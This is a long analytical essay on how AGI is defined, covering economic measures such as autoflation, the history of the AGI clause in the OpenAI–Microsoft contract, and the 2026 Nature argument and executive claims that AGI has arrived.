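Critics of economic definitions object that the value of work depends on demand and institutions as well as on the worker's ability. The shop could have made a profit with a worse manager if the office had been full of thirsty people who couldn't get drinks anywhere else. If a law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, a program that diagnoses perfectly may earn nothing, but it may earn a lot in a country without that law. The objection applies especially to the threshold of 100 billion dollars in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on.

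Freelance markets show how the value of a skill can change while the skill stays the same. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang studied more than two million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, experience and ratings became poorer predictors of who got hired, and price became a better one. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. A definition based on current prices would give more weight to this new work and less to work that AI had made cheaper, as in the imaginary economy above.

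The objection applies less to the charter than to a profit threshold. The charter requires systems to outperform people at the work, whether or not anyone pays for them, and uses economic value only to decide which work counts. A perfect diagnostic program would therefore count as outperforming people at diagnosis even if doctors kept it out of their hospitals.

Defenders of economic measures can reply that planners need to know AI's economic effects. A finance ministry that depends on income tax must forecast employment, and a machine's score on a memory test helps little with that. This is a good reason to collect data on jobs and wages, but a weaker one for defining AGI by them. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so such figures lag behind what the technology can do. A ministry that waited for tax receipts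 to fall would lose time it needed to prepare.

Planners could instead track the cost of a fixed collection of work, much as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of groceries. Mazeika and colleagues call their version of this measure "autoflation". For each project, they take the freelancer's price or the cost of an acceptable AI version, whichever is lower. Suppose three projects cost 200, 300 and 500 dollars, and an AI agent can do only the first, for 20 dollars. The total falls from 1,000 to 820 dollars, so autoflation is 18 per cent. The measure depends on both the AI's ability and its cost, and it doesn't change when a government bans the agent or clients lose interest in the work.

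A fixed collection of projects can't include jobs that don't exist yet. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this matters less for AI than for earlier machines. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people moved to, whereas an AI system that could do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new work. They add that the system must not have been fitted too closely to the existing tasks. Developers could easily break that condition by training on millions of examples of today's jobs, and a high score on the old projects would not reveal it.

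## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's definition of AGI was also a term in its contract with Microsoft. For almost seven years, what Microsoft could use and earn under the partnership depended on whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025, the companies changed who would decide this, and in April 2026 they replaced the condition with fixed dates and a limit on payments.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

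In 2019, OpenAI set up a company under its original nonprofit to raise money for computing. Investors in the company could earn profits only up to a cap. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in return for a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. GeekWire reconstructed the deal from more than 200 documents, many of which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

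OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Any system that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to OpenAI, as quoted by VentureBeat. Microsoft could keep using the existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025). The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build its own AGI.

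These limits fitted OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In a 2023 passage that Willison reprints, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying the investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working for humanity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was not very worried about the cap when she saw the terms in 2019. She wrote to colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", and she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing.

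The six members of the nonprofit's board had the authority to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Siegler, a technology writer, says they had to consult Microsoft, but he still calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest because the board oversaw OpenAI, which would gain from a declaration. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it influenced the choice of new members after the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and his colleagues vetted candidates by text message and rejected some of them. Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration, was therefore helping to choose the people who could make one, though nothing in the messages that GeekWire quotes concerns AGI.

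### A profit threshold of about 100 billion dollars

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract uses the charter's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work, but refers to one "system" instead of several. A collection of narrow tools would therefore not have qualified.

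A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. In December 2024, the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

Press accounts differ on how this threshold related to the older definition. The Decoder describes it as an additional condition, so a system would have to outperform people at most work and be able to earn the money. Ticong describes it as an alternative, so either a declaration or the profits would end Microsoft's access. If a system outperformed people at nearly everything but competition kept its price too low for much profit, Microsoft would keep its access on The Decoder's reading and lose it on Ticong's. The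 Information's phrase "only when" supports The Decoder's reading. On that reading, the threshold protected investors, because OpenAI could not cut them off until it had systems that could earn enough to pay them in full.

A model can also have the "ability to generate" profits before it has earned them. Clerk, the hypothetical model from the first section, would reach 100 billion dollars only in its fifth year, but someone who trusted the forecast could say that it had the ability from its first day. Applying the threshold would therefore have required a judgement about future profits as well as an accounting of past ones.

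The AGI threshold may also have been rising. California Insider reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return on its $13 billion investment at $92 billion. The target would grow with inflation and by another 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Four 20 per cent increases would take it to $191 billion even without inflation. If the AGI threshold followed the investors' maximum return, as The Information's wording implies, it would have become harder to reach every year for reasons unrelated to AI. This is an inference from two separate reports.

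The threshold was far off, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. One of The Information's sources also said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, the clause could hardly have hurt Microsoft before then. But the source's claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement that its licences covered only pre-AGI technology.

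### An expert panel

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. It needed Microsoft's consent, because major decisions required the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* reports that OpenAI would have lost up to $10 billion if it did not complete the change by the end of 2025. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position to ask for changes to the AGI clause.

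According to a press report from the period of the talks, summarised by OODA Loop, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025).

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 11 September, and then a full agreement. The terms that Microsoft (2025) published on 28 October kept the clause but greatly reduced its effect:

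- OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
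- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, though over a longer period.
- Microsoft's licence would remain exclusive until AGI, as would its right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it would have to keep its models below a limit on computing power, which the companies set well above what developers then used for leading models.

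A declaration could no longer deprive Microsoft of the models. It could still end Microsoft's research rights, but the agreement did not count a model's architecture, trained weights or the code for running it as research, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those whatever the panel decided.

The announcement does not explain who would sit on the panel, who would appoint its members or what evidence they would use. Siegler asked how experts could settle a definition that the rest of the world, including these companies, could not agree on. The panel could also guard only against a premature declaration of AGI, because under the published terms it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one.

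In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement on 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026). The reported profit threshold had been based on capped returns, and OpenAI had since replaced the structure that capped them. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the panel would have to judge work, profit or both.

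### Dates and a payment cap

Two months later, the companies changed the terms again. The table compares the October agreement with the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
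| Microsoft's rights to research | Until verification or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Limit on computing for Microsoft's own AGI work | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The April announcement does not use the term AGI, but it says that OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the clause is no longer in effect. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls the phrase an apparent reference to the clause.

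Their reading is well founded for the payments and the exclusive licence, which were the most valuable rights still tied to AGI. It is less certain for the research rights and the computing limit, because the announcement does not cover them. If the October term on research is still in force, a declaration of AGI could end those rights a little early, but they expire after 2030 anyway.

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, which would be 10 billion dollars a year if revenue were 50 billion. At that rate, under the October terms, OpenAI would have saved 20 billion dollars if the panel had verified AGI at the start of 2028 rather than the start of 2030. Microsoft would have lost that amount and recovered perhaps 5.4 billion of it through its 27 per cent stake in OpenAI. Under the April terms, the payments do not depend on whether or when AGI arrives.

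### Why the clause was hard to keep

The companies said the April amendment was meant to simplify the partnership, and they mentioned flexibility, certainty and greater predictability. They did not say that AGI had proved impossible to define or that they had disagreed about it. Any more specific explanation is an inference from the terms and press reports.

Each company seems to have gained from a different reading of the definition. A low threshold would release OpenAI from its obligations sooner, while a high one would extend the payments and exclusive rights Microsoft received. In 2025, OpenAI's executives reportedly believed AGI was close and Nadella doubted it, which matched these interests. Both sides may have been sincere, but neither had much reason to trust the other's judgement. In public, both played down the idea of AGI. The Decoder notes that Altman called AGI "not a super useful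 term" in August 2025, two months before he signed an agreement that relied on it.

A contract condition can work even when the parties have opposing interests. When one drug company buys another, it often promises a further payment if a regulator approves a certain drug. The buyer would rather not pay, but the regulator follows its own procedure and publishes its decision. No comparable institution decides whether a system is AGI. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls the clause "neither concrete nor easily observable", and asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance at most valuable work if law or ethics delayed its use.

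The panel would have had the authority to decide whether AGI had been reached, but no set test for doing so. If the panel had still been needed in late 2026, OpenAI could have cited GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, and Microsoft could have cited the model's failures on the Remote Labor Index. Both results are relevant to a definition based on autonomy and paid work, and experts could reasonably have disagreed about which should be decisive.

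A court might have had to settle such a dispute, and the Musk trial gives little idea of how it would have done so. AGI is part of the mission that Musk accused OpenAI of betraying, but The Information reports that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. She could limit the discussion because the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, while a lawsuit over the clause would have been about the definition of AGI.

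The new terms avoid these problems because the end of 2030 and a cap on payments are both easy to verify. However, if OpenAI built an AGI in 2027, Microsoft would have a licence to it for another five years, which the 2019 arrangement was meant to prevent. OpenAI had already given up that protection in October 2025, when it extended the licence to models developed after AGI. The rest of the clause mainly determined how the two companies divided their income, and a date works better for that.

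Ordinary bargaining probably explains the timing of the April amendment better than any difficulty with the definition of AGI. Amazon planned to invest 50 billion dollars in OpenAI, and according to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal. The amendment let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider and freed Microsoft from sharing its revenue with OpenAI. Exclusivity was one of the main things that AGI would have ended, so once the companies had agreed to end exclusivity anyway, the clause mattered less. But a final date and a cap would have been enough to limit OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By adding that the payments do not depend on technological progress, the companies evidently meant to rule out an argument about AGI as well. When OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke in September 2026 of AGI's arrival, the payments no longer depended on whether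 he was right.

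## Two claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

Brockman was not the first to say that AGI had arrived. In 2023, Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on an early version of GPT-4. Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They conceded that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but predicted that decades later people would recognise the models as the first true examples of AGI. Marcus (2023) rejected the claim within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that such announcements are hard to interpret because few people agree on what AGI is. Similarly, *Definitional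 alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about whether that was general intelligence.

Two claims in 2026 that AGI had arrived led to the same dispute, this time about much stronger models. Four academics made the first in the journal *Nature* in February, and the heads of two technology companies made the second after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September.

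### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. The other two authors are Leon Bergen and David Danks, and between them the four cover philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Their article is an invited comment, a short format for opinion rather than new research. From the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and the account that Erika Johnson wrote for the University of California, the argument can be set out in six steps:

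1. General intelligence means strong abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking or abilities beyond those of people.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
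4. The leading language models converse like people, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behaviour.
6. Therefore, some AI systems already have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three ascending tiers: basic literacy and adequate conversation, expert performance, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They say current models have reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because very few people reach it.

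They do not say exactly where general intelligence begins, because "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". A person clearly has it and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and they think we can recognise such cases without a boundary. This is a reasonable answer to the sorites paradox, but it only helps with clear cases. Their critics dispute whether a model with an expert's knowledge of mathematics and no lasting memory is one.

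The step from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor makes one when she concludes from a child's fever and particular rash that the child has measles. Her conclusion is only as good as her reasons for ruling out other illnesses. For a language model, the main alternatives to intelligence are that it recalls similar examples or relies on shortcuts that happen to work on the tests.

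### What the Turing test measured

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with two separate groups of participants in a preregistered study. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment.) Each judge talked with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes. A judge guessing at random would pick the AI system as the person 50 per cent of the time.

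When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human, rather than the real person, 73 per cent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, was picked 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. The two baseline systems were ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which was picked 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, which was picked 21 per cent of the time.

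Jones and Bergen had run two earlier tests in which each participant talked to only one partner and then said whether it was human. They ran the first on a public website (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023) and the second as a controlled experiment (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024).

| Year | Partners per conversation | Best AI system | ELIZA | Real people |
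|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One | GPT-4, 49.7% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024 | One | GPT-4, 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2025 | Two | GPT-4.5, 73% | 23% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |

The 2025 result is the most convincing of the three because participants had to compare the model directly with a person. It is good evidence of imitation but much weaker evidence of intelligence. ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o, which could write software. In the 2023 test, participants based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35 per cent) and on social and emotional traits (27 per cent). Jones and Bergen concluded that intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass.

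A judge with more time and freedom could learn more. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge can design any experience for the AI or human subject, without revealing it in advance. This would be closer to Legg's search for weak points than to a five-minute chat.

The Turing test's weakness undermines the *Nature* argument only a little, because Chen and colleagues use the test just for their lowest tier. Their argument depends much more on the expert tier, where a convincing personality would do little to help a chatbot.

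### Patterns, world models and bodies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. One is the "stochastic parrot" charge, that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on new problems. The olympiad results count strongly against the simplest version of this charge, since the organisers write new problems every year. A model that solves them must at least combine known methods in new ways.

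Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* cites Terence Tao's view that AI proofs of some open problems mainly reflect a fast search through existing techniques. Much human mathematics is done the same way, so this is weak evidence of a lack of intelligence. Their evidence from medicine is stronger. In one study, models kept giving accurate answers when the researchers withheld key inputs, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that can reach a diagnosis without the information the diagnosis depends on has probably learned a shortcut, as the skin-tumour classifier did with rulers. Recall and shortcuts therefore remain serious alternative explanations in some fields, even if they can't explain the olympiad results.

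Another objection is that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan objects on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's argument about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Chen and colleagues don't address that argument. But researchers can test their criterion, and the results so far are mixed. Othello-GPT changed its moves correctly when researchers flipped a disc in its internal representation of the board, while GPT-4 did much worse at arithmetic and chess when researchers changed a rule. The models in those experiments are old, so newer ones may well do better.

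Chen and colleagues answer the objection that AI lacks a body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and they accuse their critics of anthropocentric bias. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that defenders of the objection don't insist on a human body, and many of them consider some molluscs intelligent. They think what matters is receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, as Hawking did all his life. However, a program that writes code, runs it and corrects the errors also gets feedback, so this version of the objection no longer excludes AI agents.

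Daniel Story found a more awkward problem in the informal definition that Chen and colleagues start from, which describes general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". That definition is itself centred on people, and it arguably includes tasks that involve controlling a body. The alien on the radio would be intelligent but might not meet it. Morris and colleagues avoid this difficulty by excluding physical tasks from the start.

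### Autonomy and learning

Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not set their own goals and usually act only when a user asks. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when consulted. Such an oracle would be intelligent, so they conclude that intelligence does not require autonomy.

Conner finds this argument far too quick. He considers it plausible that a generally intelligent system has to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. The oracle example doesn't show otherwise, because the oracle may be intelligent without being generally intelligent. The example also treats autonomy as a question of who starts the work. Many cognitive tasks require someone to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned, and Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, was bad at this. A manager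 who had to be asked about every bargain would be bad at the job. If general intelligence covers almost all human cognitive tasks, this kind of autonomy is part of it, though a wish to choose one's own projects may not be.

The last of these objections is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, also writing on Daily Nous, thinks this ignores the scale of the difference, and suggests that a baby recognises a pattern while a model depends on the sheer quantity of data.

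The chess example is right about chess but less helpful for understanding general intelligence. If both masters started learning an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the one who had learned chess in a year. Under Chollet's definition, that difference in learning ability is a difference in intelligence. If intelligence is defined by present skill, the difference doesn't matter until the world changes and the slower learner has to catch up.

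### Whether behaviour is enough

Several critics deny that we should judge machines and people by the same evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin returns to the lookup table, which nobody would call intelligent even if all its answers were right. He adds that when we judge people, we already know that they have human brains and aren't secretly using a phone. Similarly, a shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but would have to look more closely after learning that a factory was making imitations.

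The table refutes a definition of intelligence as behaviour alone. It is a weaker objection to an inference to the best explanation, because no real machine could store such a table, so it can't plausibly explain a model's behaviour. The fruit comparison is the better argument. An exam grade is good evidence of a student's ability partly because we know the student hasn't read millions of exam papers. The same grade is weaker evidence of ability in a model that may have read them, so it is fair to demand more from the model, such as success on new or altered questions.

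In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only people are black boxes. Engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next token, and he says this mechanism is enough to explain its behaviour. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. No machine could pass that test, because a computer's program and inputs always account for its output. Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but his condition seems to exclude it.

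His argument also confuses the training with its result. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text doesn't tell us which procedures it learned, just as knowing about evolution doesn't tell us how a person does long division. Leon Bergen says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers had to examine the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out how it added 36 and 59.

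Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to definitions based on behaviour. They describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This is useful evidence of a weakness, but it is also a difference in behaviour, so a better test could have found it without any theory of what goes on inside. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the original standards for AGI, although that definition is based entirely on results, regardless of whether a machine uses a table.

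Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular. Developers train language models to produce text that looks human, so looking human proves little. This is a strong criticism of the Turing test but a weak one of the expert tier because, as Salvaggio acknowledges, code either runs or doesn't, and a working program is not just an imitation of one.

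### Where the conclusion depends on the definition

The *Nature* comment first sets the standard at "almost all" human cognitive tasks, but later, in the passage that Salvaggio quotes, it requires only "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", which is much easier to meet. Models that are excellent at mathematics, law and programming, and fluent in dozens of languages, plausibly have sufficient breadth. The first standard would also cover learning a job over several months or remembering a colleague's preferences, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

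The conclusion therefore follows quite easily from the looser standard but remains unproven on the stricter one. It fails if general intelligence requires learning as efficiently as a person or thinking in a similar way. The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that general intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities, so current AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. But the post adds that the term "AGI" brings to mind science-fiction robots and is often used to mean superintelligence.

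Researchers can test other parts of the argument without a definition, such as whether models solve new problems, how much small changes affect them and whether they improve with practice. Chen and colleagues are right that no single person masters every field, so a machine shouldn't need to. But people's gaps usually differ from a model's. Someone who has never studied law can learn it in three years, while a model that can't form lasting memories has a gap that affects every long task.

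### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer.

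He was more direct in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, where, according to AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that in the same interview he acknowledged that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined had not come. He emphasized whether a system can learn and adapt.

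Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, added no such qualifications when he wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that he also said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units, and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would follow. The article also says that Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

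Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI itself made no formal claim in its launch materials to have built AGI. The company's president was therefore giving a personal opinion. Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

Brockman's forecast resembles the one Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made in 2023. Both depend on future judgements, so nobody can check them today, and they differ on which model should be called AGI.

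The claim would be easier to check if it used the definition in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard considers Astra closer to the autonomy that the charter requires than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. It scored 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office tasks, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which requires a model to automate a multi-step workflow. That low score and Astra's failure on about four in five freelance projects make it very hard to argue that it already outperforms people at most paid work.

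### Astra compared with the proposed tests

The AGI Society examined the claims within a week of the launch. It observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Diario TI explains that the society separated direct results for Astra from results for earlier models, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence.

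For example, the only evidence the society could cite on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models. It may not apply to newer ones, because a more capable model doesn't automatically seem more human. GPT-4.5 needed a persona to pass, and GPT-4o did worse than ELIZA.

The only evidence on the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, is also earlier. The test may have become too easy, because nobody can fully explain how a language model produces an ordinary paragraph. Its inventors were presumably thinking of programs whose designers could explain most results.

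The society also separated Astra's achievements from those of its maker. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny. Even if it is correct, it is stronger evidence of the other model's abilities than of Astra's. OpenAI's charter might allow the two to count together, because it refers to "systems" in the plural, but Brockman and Huang were talking about one model.

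According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra has reached AGI. This conclusion is limited, because Astra has neither passed nor failed many of the proposed tests. Some of those tests may never settle the question. For example, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen requires a robot, but a system could meet several definitions of AGI without one.

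### How outside researchers responded

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability. He promised to eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such a search is close to Legg's test for minimal AGI, and it could prove Walsh wrong if it found nothing. But one such failure would not refute Chen and colleagues, who require an AGI to do, at most, almost all tasks. Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra had scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the harness, covers only a specific part of human intelligence.

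Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, also doubts that Astra is AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans it means, at what tasks and with what tools. If the definition is that unstable, though, no one can show that Astra is not AGI either, so at most the claim is unproven.

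Marcus judged Astra against ten tasks that he and Brundage had set in advance. According to Diario TI, he estimated that it might meet one or two of them, well short of the eight that they had specified as strong evidence. Marcus is a known sceptic, and nobody has run the full set of tests, but the list gives Brockman and Huang specific criteria to answer.

The research firm Forrester agreed that AGI had arrived. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Forrester had published the stages before Astra appeared and expected the first between 2026 and 2030. A system at the competent stage works within a specific domain under close supervision, handles connected tasks over several days and recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

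Forrester deserves credit for publishing its standard first. But a system that works in one domain under close supervision is not general in any of the usual senses. It would also fall far short of "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale, which requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Forrester's analysts also concede that Astra learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably. Their announcement is therefore compatible with the AGI Society's doubts, since the two groups broadly agree about what Astra can do but apply different standards.

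### The models that followed

Live Science reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the blog thezvi collects early results and reactions. On ARC-AGI-3, the new model scored 100 per cent with OpenAI's adapter and 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness. It matched Anthropic's Fable on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

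In the launch statements quoted there, Altman and his colleague Noam Brown promised less than Brockman had in September, and neither called the model AGI. Altman praised its intelligence but admitted that OpenAI had more to do to make it nice to work with. Brown wrote that it surpassed top human intelligence "in some domains".

Several people working on hard mathematics were delighted with the model, and one said it finished a project they had worked on for two months with another model. But at Every, a company of about 30 people, nobody who tried it switched to it. The review describes a model with very high intelligence and very low wisdom, which solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not reveal this problem. This evidence is anecdotal, and OpenAI may improve the model, but the reports fit the jagged profile that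 earlier tests found. Working out what a colleague wants is surely one of the abilities that people expect from a general intelligence.

### A rubric for claims of arrival

Aguilera Briones designed a rubric for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle such disputes. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- *Stated test:* could competent people apply the definition and agree on the result?
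- *Generality:* does it require a broad range of abilities that its supporters can't quietly adjust after seeing the results, or transfer to unfamiliar tasks?
- *Autonomy:* does it say whether the system has to act on its own? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- *Threshold:* does it specify the standard, including which people the system has to match?
- *Stability:* will the same rule mean the same thing later, and does any change apply only to future results?

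There is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rule. The last column below shows Aguilera Briones's own rating of the charter. He did not rate the two claims of 2026, but applying his rules to them gives roughly the results shown.

| Criterion | *Nature* comment | Brockman and Huang | OpenAI's charter |
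|---|---|---|---|
| Stated test | Partial | Low | Partial |
| Generality | Partial | Low | Partial |
| Autonomy | High | Low | Partial |
| Threshold | Low | Low | Partial |
| Stability | Low | Low | Partial |

The *Nature* comment describes kinds of evidence but gives no full list of tasks and no pass mark. It requires ability in several domains, though Chen and colleagues chose them after the models' results were known. It is clearest on autonomy, which it states is not needed. Its human standard varies between ordinary conversation and olympiad medals, and it does not specify how future researchers should apply that standard.

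Brockman and Huang get low ratings throughout because they gave no definition. If they adopted the charter, the ratings would improve, but their claim would then have to be tested against the evidence about paid work. The audit would also include the fact that Brockman's company sells Astra and Huang's sells the chips. These interests are a reason to want someone else to check the claim, though Aguilera Briones stresses that they don't make it false.

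He tried the rubric on an invented claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance at selected tasks could support that claim. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require a system to match that adult across all ten abilities, and the models they tested did not. The claim sounds convincing partly because it combines their demanding standard with an easier test.

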